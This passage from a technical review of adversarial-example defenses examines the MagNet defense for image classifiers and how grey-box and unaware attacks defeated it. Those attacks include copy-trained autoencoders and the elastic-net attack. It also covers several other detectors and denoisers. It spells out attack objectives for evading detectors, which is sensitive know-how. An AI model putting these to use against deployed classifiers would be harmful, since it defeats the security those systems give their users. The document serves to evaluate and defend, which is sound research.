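| Iterative, smaller limit | L-infinity | 95.2 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative, larger limit | L-infinity | 72.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
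| Iterative, smaller limit | L2 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterative, larger limit | L2 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool | L-infinity | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| C&W | L2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| C&W | L-infinity | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| C&W | L0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

On MNIST, the defended classifier's accuracy is above 99 per cent against nine of the ten attacks, but six of those nine are weak. The fast gradient attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.01, compared with the 0.25 used by Goodfellow and colleagues, and the undefended classifier still got more than 90 per cent of the images right. Even the strongest of the six attacks fooled the undefended classifier only 28 per cent of the time. The evidence for MagNet on MNIST therefore comes from DeepFool and the three C&W attacks. At the time, Meng and Chen knew of no other effective defense against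 C&W.

The CIFAR-10 attacks were stronger, and MagNet's worst result was 76.3 per cent. When two attacks differed only in their limit on the size of the change, MagNet did better against the larger change, as one would expect of a system that looks for departures from normal data. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed with a small, efficient change.

MagNet also reduced accuracy on normal images, from 99.4 to 99.1 per cent on MNIST and from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the second reduction small, though it means about two-fifths more errors. The detectors' false alarms can explain only part of it, because they were limited to a total of 2.5 per cent of normal images. The reformer must therefore have turned some correct labels into wrong ones.

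### Why accuracy dips at middle confidence

The C&W attack was the main test of MagNet, so Meng and Chen ran it over a range of confidence settings, from $\kappa = 0$ to 40 on MNIST and to 100 on CIFAR-10. At every setting, the classifier alone misclassified nearly every image, while accuracy with MagNet stayed above 99 per cent on MNIST and above 80 per cent on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, MagNet's accuracy starts high, falls at intermediate values of $\kappa$ and rises again. At $\kappa = 0$ the classifier only slightly favors the wrong label, and the reformer's small change to the image is usually enough to correct it. At high $\kappa$ the reformer fails, but the autoencoder reconstructs the heavily distorted image poorly, so the detectors reject it. In between, some images have changed too much for the reformer to repair but too little for the detectors to notice. Meng and Chen call this dip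 a window of opportunity for the attacker. They expected one on MNIST too, and attributed its absence to the strength of the classifier and of MagNet there.

The curve shows defended accuracy at each setting separately. Accuracy could be lower than the curve's lowest point against an attacker who uses the best setting for each image. Meng and Chen did not compute that accuracy, or the accuracy against an attacker who uses the best of the ten attacks for each image.

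Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own MagNet with the published designs and settings but could not reproduce its results, even with Meng's help with the training. Their attacker, too, was unaware of MagNet. On MNIST, defended accuracy dipped to 90 per cent at confidence levels between 10 and 20, a dip missing from Meng and Chen's results. On CIFAR-10, 52 per cent of the C&W images evaded the defense at $\kappa = 20$, whereas Meng and Chen had reported fewer than 20 per cent at any setting. Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was weaker, with 86.9 per cent accuracy on normal images, which may explain part of the gap.

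When Lu and colleagues raised the number of filters per layer in the autoencoders from 3 to 256, following suggestions from Meng, their version of MagNet did better against the C&W attack on both datasets. On MNIST, adding the two divergence detectors raised the defended accuracy above 96 per cent at every confidence level but lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.1 to 97.8 per cent. An attack that also penalizes the L1 size of the change still defeated many of these stronger versions.

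Meng and Chen's public code covered only part of their work, which made it hard to settle which CIFAR-10 figures are right. They describe the code as a demonstration of the blackbox defense against the C&W attack, with ready-made attack images and no attack code. Carlini and Wagner, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, found no implementation of the CIFAR-10 defense in the code and had to rebuild the defense from its description.

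### The grey-box test

Meng and Chen added randomness to defend against attackers who know about MagNet. MagNet keeps a collection of autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each image. They compared this to a secret key in cryptography, and reasoned that an attacker would have to find an image that fools the whole collection, which would be harder if the collection were larger and more varied.

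Autoencoders trained on the same images for the same purpose tend to resemble one another, so an image that gets past one might well get past the rest. To push them apart, Meng and Chen trained $n$ autoencoders together with a loss that rewards difference:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x,\, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x),\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

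MSE is the mean squared error between two images. The first sum is small when every autoencoder copies $x$ well. The second sum is subtracted, so the loss also falls when the copies differ more from their average. A larger $\alpha$ gives up more copying quality for variety. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders with the same architecture, separately for three passes through the data and then together for ten more with $\alpha = 0.2$.

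They tested the collection only on CIFAR-10, where the C&W attack is more effective than on MNIST. They also removed the detectors, because the published C&W attack handles a single network, while MagNet's detector and reformer work separately. Without detectors MagNet has no protection against high-confidence images, so they considered it fair to attack only at $\kappa = 0$. They then computed adversarial images against the classifier combined with one autoencoder, and classified these images with each of the eight autoencoders. The table gives the defended accuracy on images computed against autoencoder A.

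| MagNet uses | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 0.0 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 81.1 |

The images computed against the other seven autoencoders gave the same pattern. Accuracy was at most 0.1 per cent when MagNet used the autoencoder under attack and between 90.5 and 94.1 per cent when it used a different one.

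Meng and Chen report accuracy above 80 per cent under graybox attack when MagNet picks an autoencoder at random. This figure is the average of the other eight entries: (0.0 + 92.1 + 93.2 + 92.8 + 93.3 + 92.8 + 92.5 + 92.3) / 8 = 81.1. The attack fails about 93 per cent of the time unless MagNet picks autoencoder A, which it does one time in eight. With $n$ autoencoders the average would be about $92.7 \times (n-1)/n$, or 87 per cent for sixteen. The increase would come entirely from the lower chance of picking autoencoder A, since none of the autoencoders would be harder to fool. If MagNet picks again for each submission, an attacker who may submit the same image ten times has a chance of 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, about 74 per cent, of meeting autoencoder A at least once.

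The seven entries near 92 per cent show that the attack did no visible harm to any autoencoder except its target, since the autoencoders had an accuracy of about 89 per cent on normal test images. Low-confidence images computed through one autoencoder therefore do not transfer to another. This finding is narrow, because C&W images transfer worst at $\kappa = 0$. Meng and Chen kept $\kappa$ at 0 because they had removed the detectors, but they could have kept the detectors. Carlini and Wagner's method of treating "adversarial" as one more class, published in the same year, lets the C&W attack run on a classifier and a detector together.

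The largest gap is the attack on several autoencoders at once, which Meng and Chen assumed would take too much computation. With eight autoencoders, each step of the search would take about eight times as much computation as with one. An attacker can add up the eight losses without any new method, and Carlini and Wagner soon attacked MagNet in much this way, using autoencoders they had trained themselves.

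Meng and Chen also did not run the same test on eight autoencoders trained without the diversity loss, so it is unclear whether the loss made the images less likely to transfer or whether training the autoencoders separately would have worked as well. The loss rewards autoencoders whose copies of an image differ in their pixels, but the same images may still fool those autoencoders. Meng and Chen leave theoretical analysis aside and list more autoencoders, different designs and stronger penalties on similarity as future work.

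### What Meng and Chen conceded

Meng and Chen claimed no security against an attacker who has all the parameters, and in the slides of their conference talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, they wrote, "Whitebox defense is not practical." The C&W attack succeeded every time they ran it on the reformer. Their explanation is that MagNet and the classifier together are just another classifier, and that any classifier short of human judgement has adversarial examples.

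The slides also give the grey-box attacker more knowledge than the paper does. He knows the possible defenses, and the only thing he does not know in advance is which of them MagNet will use at run time. If he also knows their parameters, he is missing only the random draw, and Athalye and colleagues would call that white-box access. An attacker who knows that much would have good reason to attack all the autoencoders together.

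Meng and Chen proposed a way to compare defenses without using any attack. The tester would alter each of a set of normal images at random, within a fixed distance, and count the errors. They admitted that a competent classifier would get most of these images right, so the tester would need a great many. The test would measure how a system does on typical nearby images, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one.

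Meng and Chen thought their results would probably carry over to other attacks, because they had not trained MagNet on any attack. They assumed that some function can measure an image's distance to the manifold, and that another can move the image closer to it without visibly changing it. They took MagNet's high accuracy as evidence for both assumptions, but wrote that without a stronger argument they could not rule out that their results were good only because the attacks were "not powerful enough". The slides repeat the assumptions but leave out this caveat. In the paper, Meng and Chen hoped that others would look for stronger attacks, and Carlini and Wagner published one in November 2017.

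## How MagNet was broken by grey-box and by unaware attackers

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was effective against grey-box attackers, who know how it works but do not have its trained autoencoders, and against unaware attackers, who do not know it exists. Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a grey-box attack in November 2017, and Lu, Chen and colleagues defeated it with an unaware attack in 2018.

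### Training copies of the autoencoders

MagNet relies on choosing an autoencoder at random to defend against grey-box attackers. Meng and Chen wrote in their conference slides that "security rests on model diversity". But a grey-box attacker knows how the defender trained the autoencoders, so he can train more of the same kind.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders for the attacker and 16 different ones for the defender. They then searched for images that fooled all 32, expecting these to fool the defender's 16 as well. Meng and Chen had thought this infeasible, but the networks are tiny. Even the larger of their two MNIST designs has only about 300 adjustable parameters, so an attacker can train dozens with little computation.

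The search minimizes an extended version of the C&W expression:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell_c(x') + d\cdot \ell_d(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small, as before. The second pushes the classifier towards the target label $t$ through every one of the attacker's reformers $R_j$:

$$\ell_c(x') = \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 1$. Suppose the attacker has three reformers, and the target class's logit leads the others by 4 with the first reformer and by 2 with the second, but trails by 0.5 with the third. The first two terms of the sum have already reached their minimum of −1, so the attack keeps working only on the third reformer, which it has not yet fooled.

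The last term deals with the detectors. If $D_j$ is a detector's alarm score and $\tau_j$ its threshold, then

$$\ell_d(x') = \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big)$$

A detector adds to this sum only when it flags the image. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the attacker needs the whole sum to be zero. Carlini and Wagner found the constants $c$ and $d$ together by binary search. The extra term let them keep the detectors in place, which Meng and Chen had removed in their own grey-box test.

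An image that gets past the attacker's copies might still fail against the defender's autoencoders, which differ slightly. To allow for this, Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 1 instead of 0, so that the wrong label has to win by a margin with every copy. They also made the attacker's detectors stricter, with thresholds that flag 1 per cent of normal images, compared with 0.1 per cent for the defender's. An image that only just passes the strict detectors therefore has some room to spare with the defender's.

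Carlini and Wagner mention only a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which Meng and Chen used on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen allowed a higher rate. If Carlini and Wagner used 0.1 per cent there too, their copy of MagNet let through more images than the original would have and was easier to attack.

### What the grey-box attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner trained their own models, using Meng and Chen's public code for MNIST and their own reconstruction of the defense and the classifier for CIFAR-10. They attacked the first 1,000 test images, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each image with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. Targeted attacks like these are harder than the untargeted attacks in Meng and Chen's tests.

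| Dataset | Classifier | Attack success (per cent) | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 100 | 1.64 |
| MNIST | with MagNet | 99 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 100 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | with MagNet | 100 | 0.45 |

On MNIST, an L2 distance of 2.25 equals the distance from changing five pixels from black to white. Without MagNet, the attacker needed the equivalent of changing fewer than three.

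The distortion rose by 37 per cent on MNIST and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, Carlini and Wagner put the gain in robustness at about 30 per cent for all three defenses they broke (MagNet, APE-GAN and "Efficient Defenses"), which is too low for MagNet, especially on CIFAR-10. Even the 50 per cent gain is small. Attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers in their tests of the other two defenses needed distortions of 0.43 and 0.56, so MagNet only brought its classifier into the range of undefended ones. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the confidence or the threshold, and they expected tuning to reduce the distortion further.

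Meng and Chen had found that images computed against one autoencoder almost never fooled another. Carlini and Wagner used more autoencoders, a higher confidence and a loss that included the detectors. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The attacker had the same knowledge in both tests, so their attack's success still shows that Meng and Chen's images failed to transfer because the attack was weak.

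Carlini and Wagner do not mention the extra loss that Meng and Chen used to make their autoencoders differ from one another. If Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's 16 autoencoders without it, more varied autoencoders might have resisted the attack better. But a grey-box attacker also knows about this loss and can use it to train his own 32 autoencoders.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers who claim grey-box security test it by attacking a copy of their own defense, because an attacker who lacks the exact parameters can do better than computing adversarial images for the undefended classifier. They also advise trying an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defense before claiming any robustness.

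### An attack that leaves most pixels alone

The grey-box attack does not affect MagNet's main results, which concern an attacker who does not know about the defense. To test those, Lu and colleagues used the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had developed for general use. EAD adds an L1 penalty to the C&W expression:

$$c\cdot \ell(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

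Here $\ell$ is the C&W label term, and the constant $\beta$ weights the L1 norm of the change. With $\beta = 0$, the expression is the C&W attack's objective.

The L1 penalty matters most for tiny changes. If the attacker changes a pixel by 0.001, the squared L2 term rises by only 0.000001, while the L1 term, with $\beta = 0.01$, rises by 0.00001, ten times as much. For a change of 0.5, the squared term rises by 0.25 and the L1 term by only 0.005. The C&W attack can therefore spread faint changes over many pixels with almost no penalty, while EAD's L1 term penalizes each of them.

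The L1 penalty has no gradient at zero. Chen and colleagues first tried the C&W attack's optimization method, which expresses each pixel using the tanh function, but the penalty had almost no effect. When they raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the mean L1 size of the perturbation stayed at about 22.

They then switched to a method that treats the penalty separately. At each step the program computes a tentative new image $z$ by following the gradient of the other two terms. It then adjusts each pixel according to how far $z_i$ has moved from the original value $x_i$:

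$$S_\beta(z)_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\, 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\, 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and a pixel starts at 0.50. A tentative value of 0.506 is reset to 0.50, while a tentative value of 0.53 becomes 0.52. Pixels that matter little to the classifier therefore keep their original values, and the others change by slightly less than they would from the gradient step alone. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 cut the mean L1 size of the perturbation from 22.6 to 13.6. The L2 size rose from 1.95 to 2.40 because the attack made larger changes to fewer pixels.

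The search usually finds many successful adversarial images. EAD keeps the one with either the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty or the smallest L1 size.

Chen and colleagues also found that EAD images transfer better than C&W images. When they computed images on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on one protected by defensive distillation, EAD succeeded nearly 99 per cent of the time and C&W at most 88 per cent. An attacker who is unaware of a defense depends entirely on transfer, so EAD was a natural attack to try on MagNet.

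### The attack by someone unaware of MagNet

In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu and colleagues generated untargeted adversarial images against the undefended classifier, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and tried confidence settings from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, in steps of 5. The table shows the most successful setting for each attack.

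| Dataset | Attack | Confidence κ | Success against MagNet (per cent) | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 15 | 10 | 1.48 |
| MNIST | EAD | 15 | 90 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 20 | 52 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 15 | 80 | 0.81 |

EAD's changes were almost twice as large as C&W's on MNIST by the L2 measure, and about six times as large on CIFAR-10. With a smaller $\beta$, the CIFAR-10 attack needed smaller changes, and it succeeded 69 per cent of the time at an L2 distortion of 0.24.

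The L1 figures are less reliable. For the MNIST attack in the table, Lu and colleagues report a mean L1 distortion of 0.43, which is smaller than the L2 distortion they report. This is impossible, because the L1 size of a change is never smaller than its L2 size. All but one of the other EAD results on MNIST have the same problem, so the L2 figures for MNIST should also be read with some caution. The CIFAR-10 figures are at least consistent with each other. There, EAD's mean L1 distortion is 2.9, compared with 3.7 for C&W.

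EAD's success must depend partly on which pixels it changes, not only on how much it changes the images. The C&W attack also makes larger changes at higher confidence, but it got at most 10 per cent of its MNIST images past the defense at any setting. Lu and colleagues suggest that EAD's shrinkage step removes changes to unimportant pixels and leaves a sharper, more effective pattern, which is plausible, though they did not test it on its own. They did test whether MagNet failed because its autoencoders had learned to minimize squared error, an L2 measure. With autoencoders trained on absolute error instead, MagNet still stopped C&W and still failed against EAD.

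Lu and colleagues chose the confidence setting and $\beta$ after seeing which values worked best against MagNet. A truly unaware attacker could not do this and might choose a less effective setting, so the figures of 90 and 80 per cent are the best such an attacker could expect from a single setting. This matters less for judging Meng and Chen's claim, because they reported high accuracy at every confidence setting they tried. A similar attack succeeding at one setting is enough to show that this protection was specific to C&W.

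Knowing about MagNet still helps an attacker. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box images got past the defense at least 99 per cent of the time and made the classifier give the label the attacker chose, with L2 distortions of 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The EAD attack, made without knowledge of MagNet, succeeded less often and needed more distortion, even though any wrong label counted as a success. The two groups used different classifiers and different copies of MagNet, so their results are only roughly comparable.

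### Strengthening MagNet against the wrong attack

Lu and colleagues also attacked the stronger versions of MagNet that they had built with Meng's advice. The table gives EAD's highest success rate against each version, in per cent.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | 90.2 | 79.8 |
| Two divergence detectors added | 55.6 | already in the published design |
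| 256 filters per layer instead of 3 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Both changes | 66.3 | same as the row above |

On MNIST, the divergence detectors stopped more than a third of the EAD images that had got past the published design, but more than half of all EAD images still succeeded.

The additional filters made MagNet more robust against C&W but less robust against EAD at its strongest settings. On CIFAR-10, EAD's highest success rate rose from 80 to 94 per cent. One likely reason is that a larger autoencoder copies its input more faithfully, including strong changes the attacker has made to a few pixels. At $\beta = 0.001$, where EAD is closest to C&W, the larger autoencoders still helped, reducing the highest success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69 to 56 per cent.

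A defender who chose between these designs using only C&W images would have picked the larger autoencoders, which made the system easier to attack. The tests against an unaware attacker could not have revealed this, because all their images came from attacks that the larger autoencoders handled well.

### Whose MagNet did the attackers break?

Meng's public demonstration code requires users to train the autoencoders themselves. Carlini and Wagner trained their own, as did Lu and colleagues, who could not reproduce the original results. Neither group attacked the trained models behind Meng and Chen's published results.

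On MNIST, Lu and colleagues' copy of MagNet did about ten points worse against C&W than the original, which can hardly explain EAD's 90 per cent success rate. On CIFAR-10 the gap was more than 30 points, so EAD's 80 per cent success rate might be considerably lower against the original. The comparison between EAD and C&W is more reliable because both attacks were tested on the same copy.

Meng and Chen offered MagNet as a method that anyone could apply to any classifier, so the attacks count against it even if both groups broke poor imitations. If the method works only with particular autoencoders that nobody else can train, it does not provide the protection Meng and Chen claimed. Readers also cannot check whether the original models would have resisted EAD.

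### Stochastic substitute training

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) describes another attack, which its inventors never ran on MagNet. They call it a grey-box attack, although the attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works. He can send images to the protected system and read its logits. If the defense includes a detector, he also knows that the detector is there and sees its output.

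The attacker makes many copies of each image he wants to alter, with different amounts of random noise. He sends the copies to the protected system, records the logits and trains a substitute network to reproduce them. The substitute learns from the noisy copies how the system's output changes near each image. The attacker then runs a C&W-style search on the substitute and checks each candidate image against the real system. He lowers the distortion when a candidate succeeds and raises the confidence setting if the search fails.

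Using noisy copies roughly halved the mean L2 distortion that Hashemi and colleagues needed to attack an undefended MNIST classifier, from 3.10 to 1.57. An attacker with full access to the classifier needed 1.25.

They tested the method on four defenses meant to deny the attacker useful gradients. It succeeded on every image they tried against thermometer encoding and against a defense that randomly sets half the pixels to zero. Against SafetyNet, a detector that examines activity inside the classifier, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

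The fourth defense, Defense-GAN, is the most similar to MagNet. It replaces each image with the closest match a generative network can produce, and it can reject the image if the two differ too much. The attack succeeded on 12 of 15 images, with a mean L2 distortion of 4.0. Hashemi and colleagues think the generative network removed much of the noise, so the logits varied less and gave the substitute model less to learn from.

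MagNet's reformer also smooths images, so the method might have the same difficulty there. But MagNet's autoencoders do not hide gradients, and an attacker who knows about them has the easier option of training copies, as Carlini and Wagner did. The method would be more useful to an attacker who can query a system protected by MagNet but does not know what kind of defense it uses. Hashemi and colleagues report no figure for that case.

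### Meng and Chen's claims after the attacks

Meng and Chen do not appear to have published a reply to either attack. The closest thing to a reply is the help Meng gave Lu and colleagues. Seven years after the EAD attack, the MagNet entry in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still described the defense as effective in both blackbox and graybox scenarios, as Meng and Chen had reported.

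Carlini and Wagner refuted the grey-box claim with an attacker who knew how MagNet was built but had none of its parameters. This attacker got past MagNet almost every time, even though the defense chose among 16 autoencoders. Meng and Chen's 80 per cent figure is still correct for low-confidence images computed for a single autoencoder. The attack did not test MagNet's results against unaware attackers.

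The success of the EAD attack refutes Meng and Chen's conjecture that MagNet would do as well against unaware attackers using attacks that Meng and Chen had not tried. EAD adds one penalty to C&W and changes the optimization method, and it got most of its images past Lu and colleagues' copies of MagNet. The narrower claim that MagNet stops C&W images made by an unaware attacker holds up well on MNIST, where even the weaker copy handled about 90 per cent of them correctly at every confidence setting. On CIFAR-10 this claim is in doubt until someone reproduces the original figures.

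EAD also undermines the grey-box claim, because an attacker who knows about MagNet can use the same images. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that picks its autoencoder at random. But they computed their images without any autoencoder, so hiding which one MagNet will use does not hinder the attacker. The success rate against a random choice would be the average of the rates against the individual autoencoders.

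Both attacks show only that the small autoencoders in these tests did not measure an image's distance from the manifold, or move the image closer to it, well enough. Better functions might still do both, as Meng and Chen assumed. Meng and Chen had written that their good results might be due to weak attacks, and this turned out to be largely true for the autoencoders that others trained from their description.

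## Other defenses measured against unaware and aware attackers

MagNet is the best documented defense of its kind, but researchers have tested many others against both unaware and aware attackers. Carlini and Wagner tested most of the ten detectors in their 2017 study this way. The table lists those for which they report results against both attackers using the C&W attack. Distortions are mean L2 distances.

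| Detector | Dataset | Unaware attacker's images stopped (per cent) | Distortion, no defense | Distortion, attack fitted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues: extra class | MNIST | 98.5 | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues: second network | MNIST | 98 | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues: second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Feinman and colleagues: kernel density | MNIST | detected, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
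| Feinman and colleagues: dropout | MNIST | 75 | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Feinman and colleagues: dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Li and Li: 3 × 3 blur | MNIST | 80 | 2.05 | no increase |

Wherever the study gives a success rate for the fitted attack, it is at least 98 per cent.

### Detectors trained on adversarial images

Grosse and colleagues add an eleventh class, for adversarial images, to a network that recognizes ten digits. They train a network, compute adversarial images for it, label these images as the eleventh class, and train a new network on the enlarged dataset. Gong and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues also train a second network, but its input is the activity inside the classifier instead of the pixels.

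Because Grosse's detector is part of the classifier, an aware attacker can run the C&W attack directly on the new network. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10 per cent larger than on the original network. Gong's detector is a separate network, so the attacker needs one function that combines it with the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used their function $G$, whose extra logit for the class "adversarial" is $(Z_D(x) + 1)$ times the classifier's largest logit.

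Suppose the classifier gives an image the logits 9 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4". If the detector's output $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra logit is (0.5 + 1) × 9 = 13.5 and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra logit is (−0.5 + 1) × 9 = 4.5 and $G$ outputs "7". An attacker who wants the label "1" uses the C&W attack to make the logit of "1" the largest of the four. Any image for which it is the largest also passes the detector. The attack succeeded every time against Gong's defense.

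Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. To simulate a grey-box attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a copy of Grosse's network on each half and computed images to fool one copy. Those images also fooled the other copy 98 per cent of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3. With undefended networks, the success rate was the same and the mean distortion was 5.1.

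These detectors also look better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, for which neither Grosse nor Gong had claimed protection, their detectors caught 70 per cent of an unaware attacker's images but also flagged 40 per cent of clean ones. Metzen's detector was designed for CIFAR-10 and caught 99 per cent of images from two older, weaker attacks. It caught 81 per cent of C&W images, but flagged 28 per cent of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, so a better-trained version might do somewhat better.

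### Detectors based on statistics

Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. On MNIST, the last patterns were far stronger in adversarial images than in clean ones, and a detector based on this difference caught unaware attackers. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST. The C&W attack makes some of them slightly positive. An attacker who knows this can change only the earlier patterns, and images made this way escaped the detector. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and there the method found no difference between adversarial and clean images even when the attacker was unaware of it.

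Li and Li applied the same analysis to the classifier's inner layers and passed each image through a series of small detectors, any of which could reject it. In their own tests, with an older attack, the first detector caught 80 per cent of adversarial images without a false alarm. C&W images made without knowledge of the detectors defeated the defense on MNIST. The first detector caught 62 per cent of them and raised false alarms on 37 per cent of clean images, and the whole series rejected 92 per cent of clean images.

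Kernel density estimation, by Feinman and colleagues, was the strongest of the ten on MNIST. It flags an image if the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer is unlike that for training images with the same label. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for being flagged to the C&W expression. Their search first found an ordinary adversarial image, then altered it until the detector no longer flagged it. This raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. An attacker who lacked the defender's training data, and estimated the densities from a separate 5 per cent of the images, succeeded at the same distortion.

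On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it. In 80 per cent of cases, it scored the adversarial image as more typical of its wrong class than the original image was of its true class.

### Why the first attack on dropout failed

The other detector by Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it runs. The detector runs the network $L$ times on the same image, 30 times in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and measures how much the outputs disagree:

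$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

Here $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$. If all runs agree, $U$ is 0. The detector flags the image if $U$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This assumes that a clean image keeps its label whichever units are off, while an adversarial image often loses its wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector as they had attacked Gong's, with $U(x) - \tau$ in place of $Z_D(x)$ in the formula for $G$. The detector still caught 60 per cent of the images because $U$, which is computed from probabilities instead of logits, varies too much in size during the search for any value of $c$ to work.

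They then dropped $G$ and changed the loss. They drew $K$ random choices of which units to switch off, treated each as a fixed network with logits $Z_j$, and added up the ordinary C&W label terms:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

This loss has no term for the detector. But if all $K$ networks give an image the target label, the next random network will very probably give it that label too, so the runs agree and $U$ stays low. The new attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. It resembles the attack on MagNet, which searched for images that fooled 32 autoencoders at once.

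Both attacks used full knowledge of the detector. A tester who had stopped after the first attack could have reported that dropout catches 60 per cent of images made by a full-knowledge attacker.

Dropout gave more protection than any of the other nine detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, and they call it the only one they did not break completely. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distortion an attacker needed about fivefold, whereas MagNet raised it by 50 per cent, but the changes were still invisible. An attacker cannot know which units will be off, so his image has to work on networks he has not seen. This is about as hard as making an image that transfers to another model, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the distortion of an image that does not transfer. Because the images already had to work on unseen networks, hiding the parameters added little protection. Images made with full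 knowledge of one MNIST network fooled another, trained on different data, 90 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time with 15 per cent more distortion.

### Defenses that fell to an unmodified attack

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* covers two more defenses, and existing attacks were enough to defeat both. APE-GAN puts a network in front of the classifier that rewrites each image, much as MagNet's reformer does. Its inventors trained it to restore images altered by the fast gradient sign method and claimed that it also stopped many other attacks, including C&W. "Efficient Defenses" changes the classifier itself by adding random noise to the training images and capping each unit's output at 1. Its inventors did not claim perfect security, but they expected successful attacks to change images visibly.

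The C&W attack succeeded on every image when run on the defended network. Against APE-GAN, the distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Against "Efficient Defenses", it rose from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, and training on noise without the cap on activations worked about as well.

APE-GAN increased the mean distance between the adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner examined and the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. The attack had found changes that APE-GAN's network enlarged when it rewrote the images. An unaware attacker cannot search for such changes, so tests with that attacker's images cannot show whether they exist.

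### A competition winner and a denoiser's own figures

The high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, is the most successful of these defenses by its inventors' own measurements. Liao and colleagues began with an ordinary denoiser, trained to make an altered image match the original pixel by pixel. It removed much of the attacker's change, but what remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier and still produced wrong labels. They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's response instead of the pixels:

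$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat x$ is the denoised version of the altered image, and $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier, such as the logits. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The limits are the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Defense | Clean images | Images made with the same classifier, limit 4 | The same, limit 16 | Images made with another classifier, limit 4 | The same, limit 16 |
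|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| HGD, trained on logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

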